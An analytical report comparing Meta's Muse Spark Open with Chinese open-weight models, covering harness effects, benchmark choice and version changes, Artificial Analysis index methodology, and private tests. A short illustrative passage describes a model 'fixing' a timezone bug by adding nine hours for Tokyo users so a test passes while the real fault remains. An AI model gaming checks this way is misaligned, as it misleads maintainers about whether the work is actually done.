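1. It sends the model the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. If the instructions tell the model to test its work before finishing, it is more likely to request the page at port 8080 and notice that the page is missing.
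2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to install Git, and the harness runs it. Models learn particular formats for these calls during training. In an unfamiliar format they make more errors, and each error wastes a step.
3. The harness sends back the output, usually shortened if it is long. If the installation failed and the error message was in the part that the harness cut, the model carries on as if Git were there.
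4. The record of commands and outputs keeps growing. When it gets too long, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. A summary that omits the port number could ruin the attempt.
5. The attempt ends when the model stops or when it runs out of time or tokens. Some harnesses ask the model to continue if it stops early, while others accept the unfinished work, which then fails.

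Time limits put slower models at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis measured output speeds of 43 tokens per second for Kimi K3 and 102 for Muse Spark Open, according to Aleinikov. At those speeds, 15 minutes of continuous writing would produce about 39,000 tokens from Kimi K3 and 92,000 from Muse Spark Open. If the models ran at about these speeds in Meta's tests and the time limit was tight, Kimi K3 could have failed tasks that it would have solved with more time.

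Scores also depend on how the harness handles technical faults. When a server crashes or a connection drops, the harness either repeats the attempt or counts it as a failure. If Kimi K3 really does pass 88.3% of attempts, but Meta's harness lost about ten of 267 attempts to faults and never repeated them, the model's score would fall to 85.0%. A small difference in the rules could therefore explain the whole disagreement between Meta and Moonshot, though nothing suggests that this is what happened.

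Changing the harness can shift a score by much more than 3.3 points. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites SWE-agent, a software engineering harness that raised the score of the same GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 points. Meta's own figures also vary. Its August chart showed Muse Spark 1.1 scoring 76.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while gmagazine says that Meta's model page listed 80.0 for the same model on the same test.

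A developer can also train a model to suit a harness. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Meta's statement that it "co-trained Muse Spark 1.2 with Muse Code". Meta had the model attempt tasks inside Muse Code and used the good attempts as part of its training data. Meta also adjusted the training to suit how Muse Code compacts long records and hands parts of a task to helpers called subagents. Muse Spark Open is most likely a version of the same model, so it should do better in Muse Code than in a harness it wasn't trained with.

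Users who run Muse Spark Open in Muse Code, as Meta did in its desktop demonstrations, will benefit from the training. That advantage would be a problem in the launch table only if Meta had also run the Chinese models in Muse Code. The open model's score of 76.4 suggests that Meta didn't, because a score from Muse Code should have been closer to 82.9.

### The gap under each set of scores

These are the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for the two strongest Chinese models in Meta's table. Each gap is the difference from Muse Spark Open's score of 76.4.

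| Who reported the score | Kimi K3 | Gap | GLM 5.3 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 85.0 | 8.6 | 83.9 | 7.5 |
| The model's maker | 88.3 | 11.9 | Above 83.9 | More than 7.5 |

Kimi K3 would fail half as many tasks as Muse Spark Open if Moonshot's figure is used, and about a third fewer if Meta's is used. Moonshot's figure gives a gap of 11.9 points, just larger than the margin of error for two models tested on separate sets of tasks, which is the most cautious margin available. The 8.6-point gap from Meta's figure is within that margin.

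The second row, though, compares Kimi K3 in a setup that Moonshot chose with Muse Spark Open in one that may not have suited it. A fairer comparison would use each model's best setup, with Muse Spark 1.2's score of 82.9 in Muse Code as a stand-in for the open model's. Kimi K3 would then lead by 5.4 points, or somewhat more if the extra safety training made the open model fail a few more tasks.

So Kimi K3 leads by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the setup. However, Meta's August charts had the two companies in the opposite order. DataNorth reports that Muse Spark 1.2 came second to Claude Opus 5 on all three coding tests in those charts, and that the other models included Kimi K3 running in Kimi Code. Kimi K3 therefore scored no higher there than 82.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 59.3 on DeepSWE.

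Meta didn't use the score of 88.3 that Moonshot had published for Kimi K3 in July, which would have put the model in first place. This seems to conflict with Meta's August methodology, which, according to Agentpedia, was to use makers' figures for coding tests when they existed. Perhaps Meta left the score out because it didn't come from Kimi Code.

Kimi K3 has had at least three scores on the same benchmark within three months: 88.3 from Moonshot, 85.0 from Meta in October, and 82.9 or less from Meta in August. The highest and lowest differ by at least 5.4 points, nearly as much as Qwen3.8's lead over Muse Spark Open.

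The October ranking is stronger evidence than the August one, because Meta published it against its own interest and Moonshot's figure supports the same ranking. But the August charts make the coding deficit less certain for someone choosing between the finished products, Muse Code with Meta's model and Kimi Code with Moonshot's. They also show that Meta could have made the October comparison more favourable to itself by returning to its August method.

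### Scores published without their setup

Marie's article appeared on 5 September, six weeks before the open release and after a week in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models. Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest published score on DeepSWE, at 75.4, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 74.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.4. Marie argues that these scores come from separate evaluations, though they look like entries on one leaderboard, and that the evaluations had different conditions and were only partly disclosed by the companies. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to gmagazine, so the 1.7 points between first and third place amount to about two tasks.

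For Muse Spark 1.3, Meta took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from DataCurve's public leaderboard. Google similarly took one of its figures for Claude Opus 5 from an Anthropic announcement, and OpenAI's table repeats whole series of numbers from Anthropic's.

Marie objects to treating models unequally, but accepts copying published scores and thinks a maker's own figure can be better than a rerun in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup. A company may spend weeks finding the best configuration for its new model, then use older scores or lower reasoning settings for its rivals. The result looks like a direct comparison even though the models were not tested under comparable conditions.

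Meta's scores for rival models can differ greatly from those reported by other companies. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9 for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3. On OSWorld 2.0, where models operate a computer, Anthropic reported 75.4 for Opus 5 and Meta reported 68.3. Meta's figures for its rivals are therefore not always lower, which counts against the suspicion that it systematically understates their scores.

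Combining AutomationBench scores from different tables can mislead readers. According to 凤凰网, Moonshot reported a score of 30.8 for Kimi K3. That is 3.9 points above Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 but 19.5 points below Meta's figure for the same model.

Marie's main objection applies less to the October table than to the September ones, if Meta did run all the models in one harness. The objection about disclosure is harder to apply to Meta, which has released methodology documents with several of its models. Meta's evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 describes each benchmark in detail and includes an appendix on configurations and harnesses. But few people who see a launch table read the methodology document, and news reports repeated the October scores without the setup.

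Critics can also check what Meta discloses. GodelNumbering thought that the extra processor cores and memory disqualified Meta's Terminal-Bench results, based on a line in that report saying that resources were "capped at 6 CPU cores and 8GB RAM". The line could have a more innocent meaning, that each task kept its own limit and the cap was only an overall maximum. Osmani, a software engineer who reviewed version 1.1 favourably, wanted Meta to be more open about its benchmarks and thought that this would remove most of the scepticism.

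### Which tests Meta included

The reported rows of the October table are Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, MCP-Atlas, JobBench and GDPval-AA. Muse Spark Open trails Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 on three of the five, which is some evidence that Meta didn't simply choose tests that favored its model.

Meta's choice of tests still affected the overall impression. The agentic tests on its model page for Muse Spark 1.3 were GDPval-AA, JobBench, OSWorld 2.0, AutomationBench, a web-research test called DeepSearchQA and an internal test of instruction following. Meta left out MCP-Atlas there but brought it back for the open release, where it was Meta's clearest win over the Chinese models. Meta may have had an ordinary reason for bringing it back, such as having scores for the right competitors, but without it Meta's only reported lead would be 0.4 points on JobBench.

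Meta left out common tests of computer use, web research, business workflows and long documents, though it had published results on all of these for version 1.3 only six weeks earlier. It's unclear whether leaving them out helped Meta. Tests with images or video might well have favoured Muse Spark Open, which takes both as input.

Meta's choice of Terminal-Bench version is a more serious problem. Artificial Analysis replaced version 2.1 with version 4.0 on 7 September, more than five weeks before the open release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already reporting scores on 4.0 by then, as Marie's article shows.

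Version 4.0 separates strong models much better. The scores Marie quotes from OpenAI's table range from 19.1 to 55.8, while the four known scores in Meta's October table are all between 76.4 and 85.0. When a test becomes too easy, the strongest models all score near the maximum, so the differences between them shrink. An older test has also had more time to leak into training data. Meta's use of version 2.1 may therefore have made Muse Spark Open look closer to its rivals than it would on harder terminal work.

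Using the older version, 2.1, let readers compare the new results with earlier ones, because Moonshot had published a 2.1 score for Kimi K3 and Meta had used 2.1 for all its recent models. But Meta ran the rival models itself, and could have run them on 4.0 as well.

### Which Chinese models Meta included

The Chinese models named in accounts of the table are Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. These are strong and well-known competitors, and Meta did not pick weak ones. Four others on Artificial Analysis's list at launch are not among them:

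| Model | Developer | Position relative to Muse Spark Open on that list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Above, and also above GLM 5.3 |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | Above |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | Above |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Level |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the most important omission, because 智东西 reports that it scored higher than any of the Chinese models in Meta's table. Ling-3.1-flash had only just come out, so Meta probably had no time to test it, and Step 5 was still a preview. Leaving out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is unlikely to have helped Meta much, since results showing Muse Spark Open evenly matched with a famous rival would have made it look more competitive.

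The models Meta left out matter more for its wins than for its losses. Muse Spark Open would still trail Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench no matter how many models Meta added. But it ranks first on MCP-Atlas only among the models Meta listed, and a single strong result from Xiaomi or StepFun could change that. Its lead on JobBench is 0.4 points, so almost any good model might overtake it there.

### Llama 4 and the suspicion of Meta's scores

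Many readers distrust Meta's benchmark results because Meta used specialised versions of Llama 4 in earlier tests, as Fortune recalled. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around thirtieth when LMArena tested it, and LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about the difference.

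None of the coverage of Muse Spark Open alleges anything similar, and the scores are evidence against it. Meta already had a Terminal-Bench score of 82.9 for a nearly identical closed model. Publishing that score would have put Muse Spark Open ahead of Qwen3.8 and within about two points of Kimi K3. Meta published 76.4 instead, which suggests that it tested the model it was releasing. Anyone can download the weights and check, although that was also true of Llama 4, and it is how people discovered the difference.

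Muse Wonder, the larger closed model that Meta had unveiled three days earlier, drew a related accusation. Critics said that Meta had trained it to do well on benchmarks rather than on real work, according to 虎嗅网's *花了几百亿美金，但扎克伯格的AI翻身仗栽在一盏灯上* (2026). Meta's scores put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, but it then failed badly when a tester called BridgeMind asked it to make a moving, transparent lava lamp. The article also points out that the rival models in the SWE-Marathon comparison ran in different agent tools, so the scores did not depend on the models alone. Meta conceded that Muse Wonder was weak at 3D work, according to 郑's *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀* (2026).

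One failed lava lamp is poor evidence about a model's general ability, and it involved a different model. But the accusation matters for Muse Spark Open because, unlike the Llama 4 one, outsiders can't check it by downloading the weights and repeating the tests. Doing so could show whether a company had tested a special version, but a released model trained on tasks very similar to the benchmarks would earn the same high scores for everyone. To detect that kind of training, a tester needs tasks that Meta did not choose and preferably has never seen.

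## Artificial Analysis's measurements at launch

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark Open at 39 on its Intelligence Index, against 45 for GLM 5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. This was the main outside score available at launch. Meta did not choose the tests, and almost half the score depends on tasks or answers that the firm keeps private.

### What the index measures

The index was at version 4.3 in October. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates that version to 7 September and lists its ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gives them these weights, splitting AA-Omniscience into two parts:

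| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase | Produce work for long business projects | 15% | Yes |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional documents | 10% | No |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out business workflows across several apps | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete command-line work | 10% | No |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 10% | No |
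| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer factual questions | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid giving wrong answers when it doesn't know | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 10% | No |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reason over long texts | 5% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 10% | No |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |

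Private tests make up 45% of the index by weight, which limits how much a developer could raise a model's score by training on the public tasks. A gain of 10 points on every public test would raise the index score by only 5.5 points. That would still be enough to move Muse Spark Open from 39 to about the level of Kimi K3.

AA-Briefcase has the largest weight in the index. In each scenario, the model works on a business project that lasts several simulated weeks, using source files such as spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, which now describes a later version of the index, the model has up to 500 turns per task and no internet access. AI judges then check the finished files against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and compare them with other models' files for quality of analysis and presentation. The judges are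 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces the risk of bias towards one company's models.

The firm converts these results to an Elo rating, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points to a model's AA-Briefcase score and 0.75 points to its score on the whole index.

AutomationBench-AA is the closest of the ten to the tool-use tests that Meta's model won in Meta's own table. It has 657 tasks in simulated versions of business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model earns credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for the task if it breaks a guardrail by touching something it was supposed to leave alone. GLM 5.3 scored 62.2%, not far behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.5%.

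### The same setup for every model

Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, with the same prompts and grading rules for each test. It runs AA-Briefcase in Stirrup, its own public harness, and AutomationBench-AA in the environment that came with the benchmark. As with Meta's own runs, a common setup may suit some models better than others.

When a request fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times. It then reviews any questions that still fail and doesn't publish results affected by persistent faults. Lost connections are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of several points.

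The number of attempts varies by test. Models attempt each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, and Artificial Analysis averages the results. Its methodology page lists five attempts for GDP.pdf but only one for AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, probably because agentic tasks cost much more to run.

Reasoning effort is harder to standardise because each developer defines its own settings. Artificial Analysis tested GLM 5.3 at max and Muse Spark Open at xhigh, which Meta probably also used.

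### Equal scores with different strengths

A weighted average says little about any one skill. Suppose two models differ on only two of the benchmarks:

| Part of the index | Weight | Model A | Model B | Effect on A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 70 | 50 | +1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 30 | 40 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | 85% | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Index | 100% | 38.8 | 38.8 | 0 |

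Both models would score 39, so the index would give no reason to prefer either, even though model A is clearly the better choice for automating office software and model B is the better choice for terminal work.

In July, an earlier Muse model, Muse Spark 1.1, and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 both scored 51 on the version of Artificial Analysis's index then in use. On the firm's separate Coding Index, the Muse model led by 71.3 to 68.8, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding...* GLM 5.2 must have made up the difference on other tests.

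MCP-Atlas and JobBench, the two tests that Muse Spark Open won in Meta's table, have no weight in the index. So Meta's model could be the best open-weight model at calling tools and still score 39. The index also mainly tests English text and does not measure understanding of audio or video.

### The launch standings

These are scores for open-weight models on version 4.3. Most of the Chinese models' scores come from 智东西, Kimi K3's from Aleinikov, and Qwen3.8's and GLM 5.3 Flash's from Artificial Analysis's September announcement.

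| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 44 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | 42 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | China | 41 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | China | 40 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | US | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 39 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | US | 26 |
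| Inkling | Thinking Machines | US | 26 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | US | 23 |

StepFun's Step 5 Preview also scored above Muse Spark Open. Lambert describes Meta's model as smarter than Reflection's Beam, so Beam belongs somewhere below it among the American models.

The table strongly supports Meta's written claim about US models. Muse Spark Open leads the next American model with available weights by 13 points, which is larger than the gap between Muse Spark Open and MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

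Averaging many tests makes the index less sensitive to luck than any single test. Suppose each score in the average had a standard error of 5 points, which is a high estimate for a test as large as AutomationBench-AA but about right for one with 66 or 100 tasks. If the errors were independent, the weights above would give the index a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two models would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points.

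By that rough standard, Muse Spark Open is behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, though Kimi K3's 5-point lead is close to the margin. Muse Spark Open's one-point deficit to Qwen3.8 could easily be luck. The scores are also rounded, so 39 and 40 could differ by almost nothing or by almost two points. The order of the leading Chinese models is similarly uncertain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as effectively tied on the index in August.

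Meta's existing closed model, Muse Spark 1.3, would have topped this table. It scored 48 on version 4.3 at max reasoning effort, two points above MiMo-V2.6-Pro and nine above Muse Spark Open.

### How much of the deficit is coding

Coding makes up 20% of the index, split equally between Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode. Muse Spark Open would have to trail GLM 5.3 by an average of 30 points on those two tests for coding alone to explain its 6-point deficit on the index. That gap seems far too large, since in Meta's own table GLM 5.3 led by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and, according to 智东西, by 7 points on DeepSWE.

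If the gap on Artificial Analysis's coding tests were about the same size, it would account for roughly 1.5 of the 6 points. Muse Spark Open would then have to trail GLM 5.3 by an average of almost 6 points on the other tests. The coding gap may be larger, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 separates strong models more than version 2.1 did, but even a 15-point gap would account for only half of the 6 points.

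Muse Spark Open's weakness probably extends beyond coding. Meta's launch table also includes its score on GDPval-AA v2, another component of the index. 智东西 reports that it scored 1401, behind Qwen3.8, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. In July, Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness in Muse Spark 1.1, which had improved at agentic office work but still lagged the leading models on GDPval-AA v2.

### Who measured the 39

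智东西 and Aleinikov both attribute the index score of 39 to Artificial Analysis, and the evidence strongly supports them. The news site Implicator reported instead that Meta had produced the index figures itself and that nobody had confirmed them at launch, which would make the 39 another developer-reported score.

智东西 took the figure from Artificial Analysis's ranking of open-weight models, which listed Muse Spark Open, labelled with its reasoning effort, alongside models from Xiaomi, StepFun and others. Aleinikov links to the firm's page for Muse Spark Open. Lambert also attributes the Muse models' scores to the firm. The text of Meta's launch post doesn't mention the index.

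The dates also fit. 智东西 published its article at 8:47 a.m. on 16 October in Beijing, when it was still the afternoon of 15 October in California, so Artificial Analysis's score was public within hours of the release. The firm had published Qwen3.8's score of 40 on 7 September, more than five weeks before Meta's launch, so Meta can't have been the original source of that figure.

Implicator's account may have come from a short period on launch day. On 15 October Artificial Analysis (2026) published an article calling Nemotron 3.5 Super VL "now the leading US open weight model" with a score of 26. The firm is unlikely to have written that if Muse Spark Open was already in its ranking at 39. A reporter who looked around that time could have found index figures in Meta's launch material and nothing on the firm's site to confirm them.

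A score so soon after release suggests that Artificial Analysis had early access to the model. Meta gave the firm early access to the first Muse Spark in April, and Artificial Analysis's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) says the firm "supported Meta with pre-release evaluation" of that version. Early access is common, and the score is still Artificial Analysis's own because the firm chooses the tests and grades the answers.

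Testing a model before release leaves a small gap in the evidence. The tester normally reaches the model through its developer's servers and has to trust that it is the same model the public will get. The private test questions also pass through those servers, so the developer could see them. With open weights, Artificial Analysis can repeat the tests on another company's servers and remove both concerns.

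The 39 was a single firm's result, so Implicator would be right in a narrower sense if it meant that no other organisation had repeated the measurement.

### Scores from different versions

In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on version 4.1 of the index, three points below Claude Fable 5's 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same model scored 44 on version 4.3. Muse Spark Open's 39 is 5 points below Kimi K3's score on version 4.3, but comparing it with the earlier 57 would give a misleading gap of 18 points.

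Other models' scores also fell between the summer and version 4.3:

| Model | Score before version 4.2 | Score on version 4.3 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | 14 |

Muse Spark 1.3's score fell the furthest and the fastest. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) quotes the score of 62 from Artificial Analysis's post of 2 September, five days before version 4.3 of the index came out. The model now scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis's *Muse Spark 1.3*, because the firm has since moved to version 5.

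Scores fell because the tests became harder. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models had little room left to improve. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, on which the highest score was 33.2%, and raised the private share from 20% to 40%. Version 4.3 then replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0.

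That last change alone would have lowered Kimi K3's index score by several points. Moonshot and Meta both reported that Kimi K3 scored at least 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the highest score Artificial Analysis announced for version 4.0 was GPT-6 Astra's 59.1. The test makes up 10% of the index, so if Kimi K3 went from 85 to no more than 59, it lost at least 2.6 points on the index.

No fixed formula converts scores from one version to another, because the new tests suit some models better than others. Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July and six points behind on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that a minor update, version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, raised Muse Spark 1.2's score by 2.7 points, the largest increase for any model. That increase is larger than the gap between Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8.

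The choice of tests and weights therefore affects the ranking, and another reasonable choice might put Muse Spark Open level with or slightly above Qwen3.8. Putting it ahead of GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 would probably require a very different index.

### Did Meta halve the gap with China?

Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, above GLM 5.2 but below GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The two models tie on the index, which fits his ranking. The position above GLM 5.2 is also plausible, since Muse Spark 1.1 had already tied with GLM 5.2 in July and Meta had improved its models since. According to DeepLearning.AI, GLM 5.3 is GLM 5.2 with more fine-tuning, so Lambert's ranking places Meta's model between two versions of the same Chinese model.

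Lambert also writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models has fallen "roughly by half" in many ways. On the index it fell by more:

| Chinese model | Lead over the best US model before (26) | Lead over Muse Spark Open (39) | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (46) | 20 | 7 | 65% |
| GLM 5.3 (45) | 19 | 6 | 68% |
| Kimi K3 (44) | 18 | 5 | 72% |

About a third of the gap remains. "Half" would be accurate against MiMo-V2.6-Pro only if the best earlier American model had scored 32.

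Lambert may have been considering more than the index, and a more cautious estimate is reasonable. Points on the index aren't equal steps in difficulty, and the last few may take longer to gain than the first thirteen. It is easier to defend Lambert's practical conclusion that the best American open models, once largely irrelevant to people who needed top performance, are now relevant to them, though still behind.

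### Seventh in China

智东西 interpreted the same ranking less favorably. In its headline, it called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model but asked whether the model would rank only seventh in China.

Six Chinese companies had a model that scored higher than Muse Spark Open: Xiaomi, Z.ai, StepFun, Moonshot, Ant Group and Alibaba. Muse Spark Open would tie with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for seventh if only each company's best model counted, or for eighth if every model counted, because Z.ai had two models above it.

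The headline is fair as a count but makes the difference look larger than it is. Two of the six companies were ahead by only one or two points, which is within the likely margin of error. If those two gaps were reversed, Muse Spark Open would be fifth by the same count.

Lambert and 智东西 mostly disagree about what to compare the model with. Lambert compares it with earlier American models, which scored 26 or less, while 智东西 compares it with Chinese models that were already downloadable or soon would be. The comparison with Chinese models is more useful for someone choosing a model with no preference about where it came from.

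## Later outside tests

Two outside results from the last week of October differ on how Muse Spark Open compares with Chinese models. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, in which Chinese models had the highest scores among open-weight models. Three days later, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for legal work, put Muse Spark Open well ahead of every Chinese model.

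### What changed in version 5

The index now has nine tests in four groups, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Six tests gained or lost weight compared with version 4.3:

| Test | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5 | Private tasks or answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | No |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
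| GDPval-AA | 10% | – | No |
| SciCode | 10% | – | No |
| AA-LCR | 5% | – | No |

Tests with private tasks or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45%. The whole increase comes from FrontierCode. Both coding tests in version 4.3 were public, so private tasks now count towards the coding score for the first time since Muse Spark Open came out.

These changes could help or hurt Meta's model. GDPval-AA, on which it trailed its Chinese rivals, no longer counts toward the index. But coding, its other known weakness, went from 20% of the index to 25%.

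Artificial Analysis also made some of the remaining tests harder. For CritPt, the physics test, it removed 30 questions from a revised set of 70 because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific work in a terminal, is so hard for open-weight models that it barely separates them. The best open-weight model scored 13%, and most of those the firm tested scored below 10%. The test counts for 15% of the index, so the difference between 13% and zero is worth about two points.

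### Code that a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its 132 tasks are changes to real open-source projects. A model's change is graded on whether a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, would merge it.

This is a higher standard than passing tests. Suppose users in Tokyo report that a calendar program shows them the wrong day. A model could fix this by adding nine hours for users in Tokyo. A test based on the report would pass, but a maintainer would probably reject the change, since people in Seoul and Sydney would still see the wrong day and the next programmer would have to untangle the special case.

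Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a scoring method that combines automated tests with a rubric applied by an AI judge. An attempt that fails any "blocking" check scores zero. Each model attempts every task three times in the firm's Stirrup harness. The AI judge stands in for the projects' maintainers, who may have different standards for acceptable code.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%. The best open-weight model, at 28%, was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an update of the DeepSeek model that had tied with Muse Spark Open at launch.

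A model's results on terminal work may not carry over to FrontierCode. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compared Muse Ember, a new closed model from Meta, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Muse Ember scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9% to 32.8%) but lower on FrontierCode (27.2% to 34.9%). Meta's training may have prepared the model better for Terminal-Bench, which is public, than for FrontierCode, which is private, or the model may be better at getting things to work than at writing tidy code. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that Muse Spark Open would trail by as much on FrontierCode as it does on Terminal-Bench.

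### Where Muse Spark Open stands on version 5

The text of Artificial Analysis's announcement gives no score for Muse Spark Open on the index or on FrontierCode. It lists GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 as the highest-scoring models with released weights on the index, both at 32. If the firm had tested Muse Spark Open by then, the model scored no higher than 32 on the index and no higher than 28% on FrontierCode.

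Many models had no version 5 total score at first. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, recorded on 2 November that 87 of the models in it had a page on Artificial Analysis's site but only 15 had a version 5 total score.

Muse Spark Open's 39 on version 4.3 doesn't settle its version 5 score either, since other models fell by different amounts:

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Fall |
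| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 45 | 32 | 13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 37 | 11 |

The upper limit of 32 is consistent with the launch result that put GLM 5.3 ahead of Muse Spark Open, but adds little to it. The limit doesn't show how Muse Spark Open compares with Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, because neither is among the leaders in the announcement and so the same limit applies to them.

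Reasoning effort also matters more than it did. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at max. The top two settings seem to differ less, at least for Meta's models. Muse Ember scores 34 at xhigh and 36 at max. At launch, Artificial Analysis tested Muse Spark Open at xhigh and GLM 5.3 at max. If it uses the same settings on version 5, they could account for a couple of points of any gap between the two models.

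### What private coding tests can show

Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but its tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Most suspicion of this has fallen on Meta, though Moonshot and Z.ai had the same opportunity. On an unseen test, the Chinese lead would shrink if Moonshot and Z.ai trained on the tasks more than Meta did, and grow if Meta trained on them more. A private test like FrontierCode is the most direct way to find out, once all the models have scores on it.

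Even then, the results may not show which model is better. If two models each pass about 28% of 132 tasks, and each is tested on a separate set, the 95% margin of error for the gap between their scores is about 11 points. With shared tasks and three attempts at each, a gap of seven or eight points could still be hard to distinguish from chance.

Private tasks can also contain mistakes that outsiders can't notice. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, keeps part of its Legal Agent Benchmark private, and Vals AI uses that part for its leaderboard. According to Vals AI, Harvey recently removed 17 grading criteria that no model could have met and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. A model has to meet every criterion to pass a task, so if the 17 were all in different tasks, no model could have passed 14% of the 120 tasks.

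An error like this lowers all the scores but doesn't necessarily change the ranking. An error that affected one model's usual way of working would be worse, and just as hard to detect from outside.

### Legal work on a private test

The corrected legal test is the strongest outside evidence in Muse Spark Open's favour. In each task, the model receives a folder of documents and must produce a piece of legal work in an area such as mergers, data privacy or litigation. It can read, write, edit and search files and run commands, but has no internet access. It also has instructions for producing Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

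Two AI judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then check the work against the criteria for that task. For each judge, Vals AI calculates the percentage of tasks on which the model met every criterion, then averages the two percentages to get the final score. Because of this averaging, some models below are credited with half a task.

| Model | Score | Tasks passed, out of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
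| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 27.08% | 32.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.00% | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 15.42% | 18.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 14.58% | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 14.17% | 17 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13.75% | 16.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.92% | 15.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11.67% | 14 |
| Beam | 4.58% | 5.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 3.75% | 4.5 |

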